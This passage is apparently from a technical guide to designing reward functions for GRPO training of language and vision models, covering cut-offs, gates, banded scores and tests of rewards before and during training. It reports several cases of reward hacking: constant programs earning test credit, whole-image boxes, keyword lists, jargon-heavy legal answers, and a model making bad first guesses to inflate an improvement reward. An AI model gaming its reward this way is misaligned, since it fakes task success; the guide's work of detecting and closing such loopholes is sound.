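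The second task is a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which is to find the number of pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. One way to solve it is to factorise the left side into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), add the 67 pairs that make the first factor zero to the 51 that make the second zero, and subtract 1 because x = y = 0 is counted twice, which gives 117. The graded reward was a process reward, meaning it scored the steps as well as the result. A language model checked each output for five key parts of the solution, and later parts earned exponentially more.

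The team trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was unmodified, one had first learned from the correct answer, and one had first learned to avoid it.

| Starting model | Before | Binary reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good process reward produced the jump to 92.2%. Some successful outputs combined steps differently from the solution used for fine-tuning. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces.

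The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The unmodified model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts, and Qwen3-1.7B already produced the quote about once in 200. The version that never gave the right answer before training with the process reward still never gave it afterward, although its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it did relearn some of the steps. Both tasks also test the model only on the target it trained for, so the results don't establish whether it would have improved on any other problem. Writing a detailed marking scheme is feasible for one problem but would be a lot of work for thousands.

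Agnostics is a counterexample, because a binary reward worked there from a much lower starting point. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved the Fortran training problems in only 0.09% of attempts, or 158 times in as many attempts as a training run makes. If those successes had been spread evenly, only about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would have contained one. Yet training with a binary reward raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench problems in Fortran from about 0% to 15%.

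This is consistent with the quote experiment, where a model starting at 0.48% barely learned. An average of 0.09% over 5,369 problems can include some easy ones that the model solves fairly often. Learning to write valid Fortran for those also helps with the harder ones, whereas a model that must produce one exact quote has nothing easier to practise on. The team had also added programming tips to the training prompts to prevent common mistakes.

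### When to give partial credit

The designer should first measure how often the starting model fully succeeds, both on average and on each problem. Suppose the average success rate is 10%. If the model solves every problem 10% of the time, only 19% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and a binary reward will usually work. If it solves a fifth of the problems half the time and never solves the rest, 80% of groups contain no success. Even then, skills learned on the easier problems may carry over to the others, as they probably did in Fortran. Adding easier problems or better instructions is therefore worth trying before partial credit, since neither changes what the reward measures.

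Partial credit also needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to full success. Edit distance provides this for a fixed quote, because every correction removes a difference from the only acceptable output. The process reward provided it for the AIME problem because its five parts belonged to a valid solution. A pass rate often doesn't, since moving from 84% to 100% may require a different algorithm. One way to check is to give the starting model some of its own failed programs to repair. If it fixes programs with high pass rates no more often than programs with low ones, the pass rate is a poor measure of progress.

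Finally, a model may be able to earn partial credit without attempting the task. One of the Agnostics training problems is to decide whether a number is non-prime, and the correct outputs in its two example tests are "False" for 2 and "True" for 10. A program that always prints "True" passes 50% of them. The designer can find such shortcuts in minutes by scoring an empty program and a few constant answers. If any of these earns credit, the designer can add tests that it fails, or give partial credit only when the output also meets a condition that a constant can't satisfy.

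## Setting thresholds, steps and gates

Several mappings fall between the raw similarity score and a strict match. The table applies them to four outputs with scores s of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90. In the gate row, the output that scores 0.90 breaks a mandatory rule.

| Mapping | Reward | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | s | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Single cut-off | 1 if s ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
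| Zero below, rescaled above | max(0, (s − 0.5)/0.5) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Three levels | 1 from 0.7, 0.5 from 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gate | s if the rule holds, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Rising cut-off, early | 1 if s ≥ 0.3, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising cut-off, late | 1 if s ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under GRPO, the raw scores give the four outputs advantages of −1.24, −0.41, +0.14 and +1.51. With the single cut-off, the first output gets −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each, so an output that scored 0.55 gets the same advantage as one that scored 0.90.

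### A single cut-off

A cut-off makes sense when small differences in the score mean little, because it gives all outputs on the same side the same reward. But it doesn't reward further improvement in an output that already passes, and a group whose outputs all land on one side provides no training signal. A low cut-off lets more outputs pass with room left to improve, while a high one makes it more likely that a whole group fails.

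Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, seem to have met both. Their system finds an object in a video from a description in text or speech, sometimes with a sound or a picture as well. The model draws boxes on one frame, and a second model turns the boxes into outlines and follows them through the video. A box counts as a match if its IoU with a reference box reaches the cut-off. The reward is

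R = 0.8 · F1 + 0.2 · format

where the format term checks for a reasoning block and a readable list of boxes. The segmentation score below averages the overlap of the outlines and the accuracy of their edges.

| Cut-off | Reward during training | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | reached about 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | rose from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | about 0.20 for the first 1,500 of 4,000 steps | 21.0 |

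The score without reinforcement learning was 37.9, so two of the three runs made the model worse. (The paper gives the same 37.9 for a version that also lacks the system's other components. The proper baseline may therefore be higher, which would make the damage larger and the gain at 0.5 smaller.)

With the cut-off at 0.7, a well-formatted output earns a reward of 0.20 when none of its boxes match. If no rollout in a group has a matching box, the rewards can differ only because of format. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so even small format differences can produce large advantages.

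With the cut-off at 0.3, a box that contains the whole object can be more than three times as large as the object and still match. Ni and colleagues call this result reward hacking, but that can't fully explain it. Every box that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3, so the model trained at 0.5 would have earned at least 0.80 under the looser reward, while the model trained at 0.3 earned only 0.75. The paper reports one result per setting, so an unlucky run may account for part of the gap.

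### Zero below a cut-off, rescaled above it

With a cut-off τ, this mapping is

R = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

A thresholded reward gives zero to outputs that score below τ and more to better outputs above it. It suits embeddings because even unrelated texts often have a cosine similarity well above 0. However, all outputs below τ tie, so a weak model may get no learning signal. Raising the score to a power, as in RefineRL's squared reward, shrinks low scores without making them tie.

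Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the rescaled form to train Qwen3-4B on Tibetan in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026). They first fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples (5,000 for translation), then ran GRPO with a reward based on the similarity between the embeddings of the output and the reference. They based τ on the model's level after fine-tuning but don't report its value. The fine-tuned model's translations had an average similarity of 0.56 to the references. If τ were 0.56, an output with that similarity would earn 0 and one with a similarity of 0.78 would earn 0.5.

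Reinforcement learning raised the average similarity from 0.56 to 0.72 for translations between Tibetan and Chinese, and from 0.58 to 0.64 for Tibetan headlines. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45 on the translations. Supervised fine-tuning on all the data reached a BLEU of 0.60, but the model then did worse on a Chinese reading test, with 41.8 points against 47.0.

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the rescaled score with the raw cosine, so the benefit of rescaling is unknown. Under GRPO it may be small, because subtracting τ and dividing by 1 − τ leaves the advantages unchanged if every output in a group scores above τ. Rescaling changes them only when some outputs score below τ or the reward has a second term. With τ at 0.56, the division gives differences in similarity 2.3 times as much weight relative to the second term. Nemotron-Cascade tried a simpler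 version for code patches, with a cut-off at 0.5 and no rescaling, and it made little difference.

### A few discrete levels

Levels keep a coarse ranking and discard the differences within each step, but they exaggerate small differences across a boundary. With a step at 0.7, outputs scoring 0.69 and 0.71 get clearly different rewards, although an embedding model barely distinguishes them. If seven outputs score 0.69 and one scores 0.71, levels give the same advantages as the raw scores, +2.65 for the output at 0.71 and −0.38 for each of the others.

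In *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model watches a short clip, proposes explanations for how the person feels, and lists evidence such as a trembling voice. Part of the reward compares each piece of evidence with cues that people have checked. A piece of evidence scores 1 if its highest embedding similarity to any cue is at least 0.7, 0.5 if that similarity is at least 0.5 but below 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The reward then averages these scores. Each score has only three possible values, but the average of two scores has five, so averaging makes the steps finer.

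Liu and colleagues chose levels to stabilise the gradient, but didn't test them against the raw similarity either. When they removed the whole component, which carries a fifth of the total weight, the average F1 for the emotions fell from 43.0 to 39.3. Comparing evidence with the cues therefore seems to help, whether or not the levels do.

Levels are easier to defend when each has its own meaning. A designer can explain how RMSWeb's four levels differ because they depend on which parts of a web action match, while a cosine similarity of 0.7 has no such interpretation.

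### Gates

A gate multiplies the reward by 1 if a condition holds and by 0 if it doesn't. It is easy to write something weaker by mistake. Zhang and colleagues wanted to rule out text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese, and they call their language check a hard constraint. But their reward is a sum:

R = 1.5 · (rescaled similarity) + 1.0 · (1 if the language is consistent, otherwise 0)

A mixed text with perfect similarity gets a reward of 1.5, more than any consistent text whose rescaled similarity is below one third. Multiplying by the check would have removed this loophole. The check still worked fairly well. With a reward combining BLEU and embeddings, the average similarity was 0.62 with the check and 0.23 without it.

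Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used a true gate. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 tasks that ask for a change to an existing software project and 700 tasks in a command-line environment. In the first group, some tests check the requested behaviour and others check that everything else still works. The reward is

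R = (share of new checks passed) · (1 if every existing test passes, otherwise 0)

A solution that passes 3 of 12 new checks and breaks nothing gets a reward of 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets 0.

A weighted sum would let the model trade one kind of test for the other. Suppose half the reward came from the 12 new checks and half from the 100 existing tests. Each new check would be worth 0.042 and each existing test 0.005, so the model could break up to eight existing tests to pass one more new check and still raise its reward. Changing the weights only changes this exchange rate, whereas under the gate, no number of passed new checks can make up for a broken existing test.

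The gate also has drawbacks. A nearly finished solution that breaks one test gets the same reward as doing nothing, and if every rollout in a group breaks something, the model learns nothing from that group. Unreliable tests also do more harm. If each of 100 existing tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, about 10% of correct solutions get a reward of 0.

Such cases may be rare with a strong starting model. Before training, Kimi failed 83 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of adding new features to real projects. It broke no existing tests in 84% of the failed runs, and the median failed run passed 86% of the new checks, so the gate would have left most of these runs with partial credit.

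Partial credit is also easier to justify here than on contest problems, because experts wrote the tasks so that each stated requirement has its own checks. But the share of checks passed only roughly indicates the share of requirements met. In one DeepSWE run, the model failed 16 of the 137 new checks because of a single mistake, putting two functions in the wrong place.

After training, the model solved 43.4% of DeepSWE, compared with 26.5% in the team's own run before training and 31.0% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of issues from real projects, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Mehta and colleagues did not train a version without the gate or with a binary reward, so their results don't show how much the gate contributed. The command-line tasks in the training data had no existing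 tests, so they had no gate.

### Graded scores inside bands

A checker can also control a graded score without setting it to zero. In Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a method called HERO combines a rule-based mathematics checker with a learned reward model that grades each solution. Let x be the reward model's score, rescaled so that the worst solution with the same verdict from the checker gets 0 and the best gets 1. The reward is

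R = −α + 2αx, if the checker rejects the answer

R = 1 − β + 2βx, if the checker accepts it

With α and β at 0.05, rejected outputs receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the checker accepts the outputs that scored 0.55 and 0.90 in the first table and rejects the other two. The rewards are then −0.05 for 0.40, 0.95 for 0.55, 0.05 for 0.65 and 1.05 for 0.90. The accepted output at 0.55 now ranks far above the rejected one at 0.65. Shum and colleagues' reward for code patches similarly adds a judge's score to the test result.

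The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 problems that were easy for the rule-based checker to verify, hard for it to verify, or an even mixture of the two.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | hard to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | easy to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
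| Hard to verify | hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | easy to verify | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | hard to verify | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO also had the highest average in all six combinations with a second, weaker model, leading by 2.0 to 5.6 points. A plain weighted sum of the checker's verdict and the reward model's score did much worse. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems, the best of three weightings reached 61.4%, while HERO reached 73.2%.

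On the same problems, using a band only for rejected answers gave 68.4%, and using one only for accepted answers gave 65.2%, each with a standard error of about three points. A band for rejected answers should help more when many groups contain no accepted answer. It can also give some credit to correct answers that the checker rejects. In a sample of 750 answers to these problems, the checker accepted only 68.4% of the correct ones.

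Narrow bands limit the reward model's influence only in groups where the checker accepts some answers and rejects others. If it rejects all eight answers, GRPO rescales the differences inside the band to full size, so the model learns from the reward model alone. This is risky on hard-to-verify problems. In a run that trained on such problems with only the reward model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to almost zero between steps 50 and 150, while the reward kept rising. This may be why HERO gained least when it trained on hard-to-verify problems.

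HERO's second part multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Under the published formula, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this weight. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report gains of 1.2 points on easy-to-verify tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. Either they applied the weight after the division, or these gains are ordinary variation between runs.

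### Cut-offs that rise during training

A cut-off that is too strict at the start of training may be right later. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *MedLoc-R1* for medical images, where a model has to draw a box around a mole, a heel bone or a thyroid nodule. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an IoU of 0.5 on 35.8% of the skin images, 13.6% of the heel X-rays and 9.7% of the thyroid ultrasounds. If all images of a kind were equally hard, all eight boxes in a group would fall short of 0.5 in 3%, 31% and 44% of groups, respectively. The true shares must be higher because some images are harder than others.

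Their reward is binary throughout, but the cut-off starts at 0.3 and moves towards 0.8. It rises only when the last 30 training steps meet three conditions:

- The share of boxes that pass is high enough (80% at first, less at stricter cut-offs).
- This share doesn't vary too much from step to step.
- The average IoU exceeds the cut-off by at least 0.10.

With the paper's main settings, the cut-off would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and then 0.80. The table shows how often the boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 and of 0.8, averaged over three runs. The timed schedule uses three cut-offs, switching after 10% and 25% of training regardless of the model's performance.

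| Training | Skin, 0.5 | Skin, 0.8 | Heel, 0.5 | Heel, 0.8 | Thyroid, 0.5 | Thyroid, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.4% | 13.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 1.3% |
| Fixed cut-off at 0.5 | 64.7% | 18.6% | 66.8% | 4.2% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Timed schedule | 88.9% | 64.4% | 67.6% | 25.1% | 43.5% | 15.6% |
| Raw IoU | 92.9% | 69.3% | 74.2% | 11.5% | 57.2% | 21.9% |
| Performance-based schedule | 94.5% | 76.0% | 94.2% | 47.4% | 66.2% | 29.6% |
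| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.3% | 74.2% | 92.0% | 45.2% | 62.4% | 28.7% |

The fixed cut-off produced the worst of the trained models. On the heel images, two thirds of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 but only 4% reached 0.8, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't increase above 0.5. Raw IoU was better on every measure and needs no cut-off. The performance-based schedule was better still, though its lead on the skin images at 0.5 was small. Supervised fine-tuning on the same boxes came within about four points of the schedule on every measure, but Yang and colleagues object that the fine-tuned model gives no reasoning.

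They attribute raw IoU's weaker results to the small differences between early scores, which they say give GRPO too little contrast. This is doubtful, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. In the thyroid experiment, the cut-off may also not have risen far. The final model reached an IoU of 0.5 on only 66% of the test images, while leaving the 0.45 stage requires 80% of boxes to pass. Unless the model did much better on the training images, the cut-off would have been unlikely to rise past 0.45, and some of the gain on thyroid images may come from starting lower rather than from the later increases.

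The evidence on pacing is hard to interpret, because two schedules with the same three cut-offs (0.30, 0.55 and 0.80) scored 16 points apart on the skin images. One has a constant step of 0.25 and scored 77.1% at an IoU of 0.5. The other has decreasing steps, but its smaller step takes effect only from 0.60, and it scored 93.1%. The step size can't explain this gap, so other settings or chance must. This casts doubt on whether bad pacing explains why three schedules with constant settings scored only 71.5% to 87.9%, below raw IoU.

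The evidence for switching from a graded reward to a binary one during training is weaker than the evidence for raising a cut-off. In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment on programming problems, starting with the pass rate and switching to a binary reward after a third of training matched the final performance of using the binary reward throughout. MedLoc-R1 doesn't test such a switch, since its reward is never graded. A designer has more reason to raise a cut-off during training when a strict one would leave many groups without signal than to add a graded phase to a binary reward that already works.

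### Choosing a cut-off from the starting model's scores

A cut-off has to separate good outputs from bad ones, and the starting model's outputs have to fall on both sides of it often enough for the model to learn.

If people have labelled some outputs as right or wrong, the designer can test the first requirement with J, the share of right outputs that pass minus the share of wrong outputs that pass. Tao and colleagues published these shares for four cut-offs on their reward model's score. The last two columns of the table show the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers on a hard prompt with 10% right answers and an easy one with 90%. They are calculated with the earlier formula for GRPO, which divides J by the standard deviation of the resulting rewards.

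| Cut-off | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

The best cut-off is about 5 for the hard prompt and 1 for the easy one, so 3 is a reasonable compromise for a mixture. None of these cut-offs matches the rule-based checker's J of 0.68 on the same answers.

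For the second requirement, the designer can sample eight outputs for each of about 200 prompts, score them, and count the groups with both passes and failures at each candidate cut-off. Here is an invented example in which a third of the prompts are easy, a third are medium and a third are hard:

| Cut-off | Easy prompts, passes | Medium prompts, passes | Hard prompts, passes | Groups with both results |
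|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 70% | 30% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 5% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 0% | 22% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 loses almost nothing, since the two-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of about three points for 200 groups. A cut-off of 0.9 would waste almost four fifths of the groups.

The designer should then read about 20 outputs that score just above 0.5. If most are acceptable, 0.5 is a good cut-off. If outputs become acceptable only around 0.7, the designer can start at 0.7 and accept fewer useful groups, or start at 0.5 and raise the cut-off later.

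Repeating the count during training shows when to raise the cut-off. Suppose the pass rates have risen to 99%, 90% and 60% at a cut-off of 0.5, and to 90%, 60% and 20% at 0.7. Only 54% of groups now contain both passes and failures at 0.5, compared with 79% at 0.7, so the stricter cut-off also gives the model more to learn from.

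## Testing a reward function before and during training

A designer can also use the rollouts for choosing a cut-off to check whether the reward is worth training on. The designer only has to have a small sample judged by a trusted method, such as expert marking or a full run of a project's tests. Judging four outputs for each of 100 prompts takes about 13 hours at two minutes per output. The judge shouldn't see the reward function's scores.

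### Ranking outputs for the same prompt

GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt, so the test should do the same. For every pair of outputs that share a prompt and have different marks, the designer checks whether the reward function scores the better-marked one higher. Random scores would order half of these pairs correctly on average.

The correlation between scores and marks over the whole sample is easier to compute, but it can be misleading. This invented data set has three prompts with four answers each. An expert marked each answer out of 10, and two metrics scored the same answers, listed in the same order.

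| Prompt | Expert's marks | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 0.78, 0.84, 0.76, 0.82 | 0.65, 0.59, 0.43, 0.37 |
| Medium | 7, 6, 4, 3 | 0.62, 0.56, 0.64, 0.58 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.42, 0.36 |
| Hard | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.37, 0.44 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.37, 0.43 |

Over all 12 answers, both metrics have a correlation of 0.69 with the marks, but metric A ranks only 8 of the 18 pairs correctly, while metric B ranks 16. Metric A's correlation comes from the high scores it gives every answer to the easy prompt, perhaps because easy questions have short answers with standard wording. GRPO removes this difference between prompts by subtracting each group's average score. On the easy prompt, the best answer gets an advantage of −0.63 from metric A and +1.23 from metric B, while the worst gets +0.63 and −1.23.

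Counting pairs gives small and large mistakes the same weight. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) suggests a measure that accounts for size by multiplying each output's advantage under the reward by its advantage under the trusted judgement, then averaging over outputs and prompts. Under simplifying assumptions, a positive result means that training on the reward will at first raise true quality. Dividing both sets of advantages by their standard deviations turns the measure into the average correlation within a prompt, which is −0.15 for metric A and 0.96 for metric B.

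Eighteen pairs are far too few for a decision. With one pair from each of 200 prompts, a rate of 75% has a standard error of about three points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 60% but not from 72%. The rate doesn't have to be close to 100%. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, BLEU with five references agreed with users on about 74% of pairs, and BLEU still worked as a reward.

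The same groups show how often rewards tie. Neither invented metric gives every answer in a group the same reward, but exact match would do so in three groups if no answer repeated its reference word for word.

### Scoring non-answers and rewritten answers

Some outputs are too rare in the starting model's rollouts to appear in the sample, but training will make them common if they pay. The designer can write the obvious ones by hand:

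| Non-answer | When it can score well |
|---|---|
| Empty output | The formula divides by zero, or the program counts missing fields as matches |
| The input copied back | The reference is a light edit of the input |
| A constant | A few answers are very common |
| A very long answer | The score measures recall |
| A box around the whole image | The object is large |

In text simplification, for instance, a model that copies a 20-word sentence unchanged gets a word F1 of 0.85 if the sentence shares 17 words with its 20-word reference. A box around the whole image has an IoU of 0.6 with an object that fills 60% of it, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.5. Programs that print a constant can earn partial credit from unit tests, as the ones that always print "True" did.

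Even a low-scoring non-answer is dangerous if it scores higher than the model's real attempts. The designer can add each non-answer to the groups of attempts already collected and count how often it scores above the group's average. If the copied input does so in 30% of groups, training will reinforce copying whenever the model does it on those prompts.

*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drawing a box around a structure or a change by comparing several scans in a medical image sequence. The untrained Qwen3.5 models often returned an empty box or copied the box marked in the first image. The largest of them had an average IoU below 0.1 on seven of the eight tasks, but 0.28 on tracking an object from one slice of a scan to the next. Copying probably explains the higher score, since a structure barely moves between neighbouring slices.

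The opposite test uses correct answers that differ from the reference in notation, wording or order. An equality check should accept all of them. A similarity score will penalize most of them, so the test should also score a wrong answer that differs from the reference by one number or name. If the wrong answer scores higher than a correct one, the metric is unreliable on outputs that differ in this way. The ranking test shows how often the model's own rollouts differ this way, and therefore how much the problem matters.

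### Why optimising harder can make the model worse

A reward can pass the ranking test and still fail later, because training changes which outputs the model produces. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Good | 29% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| List of keywords | 1% | 0.9 | 0 |

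The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives the result of training. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The last column covers pairs of answers of different kinds.

| β | Keyword lists | Average reward | Average quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 14% |
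| 0.05 | 65% | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0% |

At first, the reward rises mainly because good answers replace poor ones. Once the poor answers are gone, it can rise further only if keyword lists replace good answers, which researchers call over-optimisation. This happens even though the reward function hasn't changed and ranked 95% of pairs correctly at the start.

A designer can look for exploits in a reward function without training a model. The designer samples many outputs for each prompt, picks the one with the highest reward, and has a trusted judge score it. In one example, the picked outputs have an average quality of 0.70 when chosen from 4 samples, 0.76 from 16, and 0.47 from 64. The drop at 64 shows that the highest rewards go to bad answers. The test misses exploits that are too rare to turn up in 64 samples.

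*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a real case in legal reasoning. A model trained with GRPO for 476 steps, and these are its results at three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out examples:

| Step | Reward | Held-out accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.001 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.002 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.007 |

Each accuracy has a standard error of more than five points, but comparing the model's answers before and after training leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. On 320 held-out examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence was still tiny when accuracy had already fallen by a third, so an alarm based on KL divergence alone would not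 have gone off. The correlation between the reward and correctness stayed near zero over about 15,000 scored outputs. Judging a small sample of outputs before training would probably have shown that the reward didn't track correctness.

Quality can rise and then fall during optimisation, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other patterns that researchers have found, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The pattern depends on whether the reward's errors favour outputs that optimisation can make more common. The paper also mentions a case close to similarity rewards, in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a system's score for aligning its explanations with the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the explanations mimicked the desired wording, but the system identified defects no more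 precisely than before.

A better judge helps less in training than its test results suggest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that reason before they score do better on validation sets than judges that don't, but this lead shrinks and often reverses once a model trains against them. Retraining the judge on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a judge trained only on an expert's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of each retraining.

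### What to track during training

Since the rankings can deteriorate, the designer should repeat the judged sample during training, say every 200 steps. The designer can more often take measurements that require less work: the reward and each of its parts, success on held-out prompts, output length, the share of outputs with repeated sentences, the share of tied groups, and the average spread of rewards within a group. The measure of held-out success must not be the reward itself, or it will have the same errors.

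The held-out set also has to be large enough. When Verma expanded an evaluation from 36 examples to 500, its ranking of models changed. At an accuracy of 25%, the standard error is about seven percentage points with 36 examples and two with 500.

Several of the following patterns come from Verma's catalogue of failed runs:

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out success falls | The model exploits an error in the reward | Read the highest-scoring rollouts, correct or gate the part they exploit, and go back to an earlier checkpoint |
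| Reward and length rise, held-out success is flat | The metric or the update favours long outputs | Penalise surplus text, cap the length, and average the loss within each output before averaging over outputs |
| Repetition and KL divergence rise, reward is flat or rising | Repetition earns credit and the KL penalty is too weak | Count each match once and strengthen the penalty |
| Reward stays near its minimum and most groups tie | The reward is too strict, or the program fails to extract answers | Check the extraction, then lower the cut-off or add easier prompts |
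| Reward levels off near its maximum and most groups tie | The prompts are too easy or the reward too lenient | Add harder prompts if held-out success is high, otherwise tighten the reward |
| Few groups tie, but the spread is tiny and held-out success is flat | The updates follow noise in the metric | Use a coarser score or stop dividing by the standard deviation |
| Format errors appear in evaluation but not in training | The two use different prompt templates | Use the training template for both |

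Verma's clearest example of the first pattern is an agent that answered questions using a search tool. Its reward had five parts: the word F1 of the answer, a bonus for answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. By then the agent was making about one search per question, and 88% of its answers counted as supported by the passages. The run collapsed at step 1,302, when the agent's outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

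Verma multiplied the four extra parts of the reward by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function, because lowering their weights would only have made the loophole smaller. This factor is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. Unlike an all-or-nothing gate, it still gives partly correct answers some of the extra credit. The extra parts were still needed, since a run on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, with the agent making excessive calls to the search tool.

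A drop in held-out success can also come from the evaluation. Dukre and colleagues found that their model lost 3 to 5 points after GRPO. They ran the same save-and-reload procedure with the learning rate set to zero, so the model couldn't change, and got a similar drop. The export had saved a lower limit on image resolution. When they restored the original setting, the untrained copy reproduced every earlier prediction. This control takes one evaluation run, and it makes sense to do it before changing the reward.

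### Rewarding improvement produced bad first guesses

*Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a first box, criticises it and then draws a final box. To encourage useful corrections, the team rewarded the model for how much the final box's IoU exceeded the first box's.

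In a test run with this simple form of the reward, the IoU of the first box rose for a while and then collapsed towards zero. According to the paper, the model had learned to make bad first guesses because they left more room for improvement. The improvement reward alone would have looked like growing skill at self-correction, and the problem was visible only in the separate curve for the first box.

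The published solution measures improvement from whichever is better, the model's first box or a box that SAM3, an existing segmentation model, had drawn in advance. The table compares an honest first guess with a useless one when both lead to a final IoU of 0.7 and SAM3's box scores 0.65. (It leaves out a weight that applies to all the terms equally.)

| Terms in the reward | First box 0.6 | First box 0 |
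|---|---|---|
| Final box and improvement | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| First box, final box and improvement | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| First box, final box and improvement over the better of the first box and SAM3 | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.05 = 1.35 | 0 + 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75 |

The table casts some doubt on the paper's explanation. The paper's full reward also includes a term for the first box, and if the test run kept that term, the second row applies. A useless first guess then neither raises nor lowers the reward, so the first box could drift, but these terms wouldn't drive it to zero. The reward in the first row would, so perhaps the test run lacked the term for the first box as well. In either case, using SAM3's box means that a good first guess raises the reward.

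With the corrected reward, the model gradually stopped revising because its first boxes became as good as its final ones. The trained model scored 75.4 when the team asked it for a single answer and 75.6 with the full procedure. A model trained without the criticism and the second box scored 74.0, so including those steps in training helped a little, even though using them afterwards added only 0.2 points.

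The team closed some other loopholes in advance. A part must lie inside its object, and the easiest way to satisfy that rule is to return the object's box again, so the reward also requires the part's box to be smaller than the object's and different from it. Another term penalises oversized boxes, and the penalty reaches its maximum when the box is twice as large as the reference.

### An average gain that hid a loss

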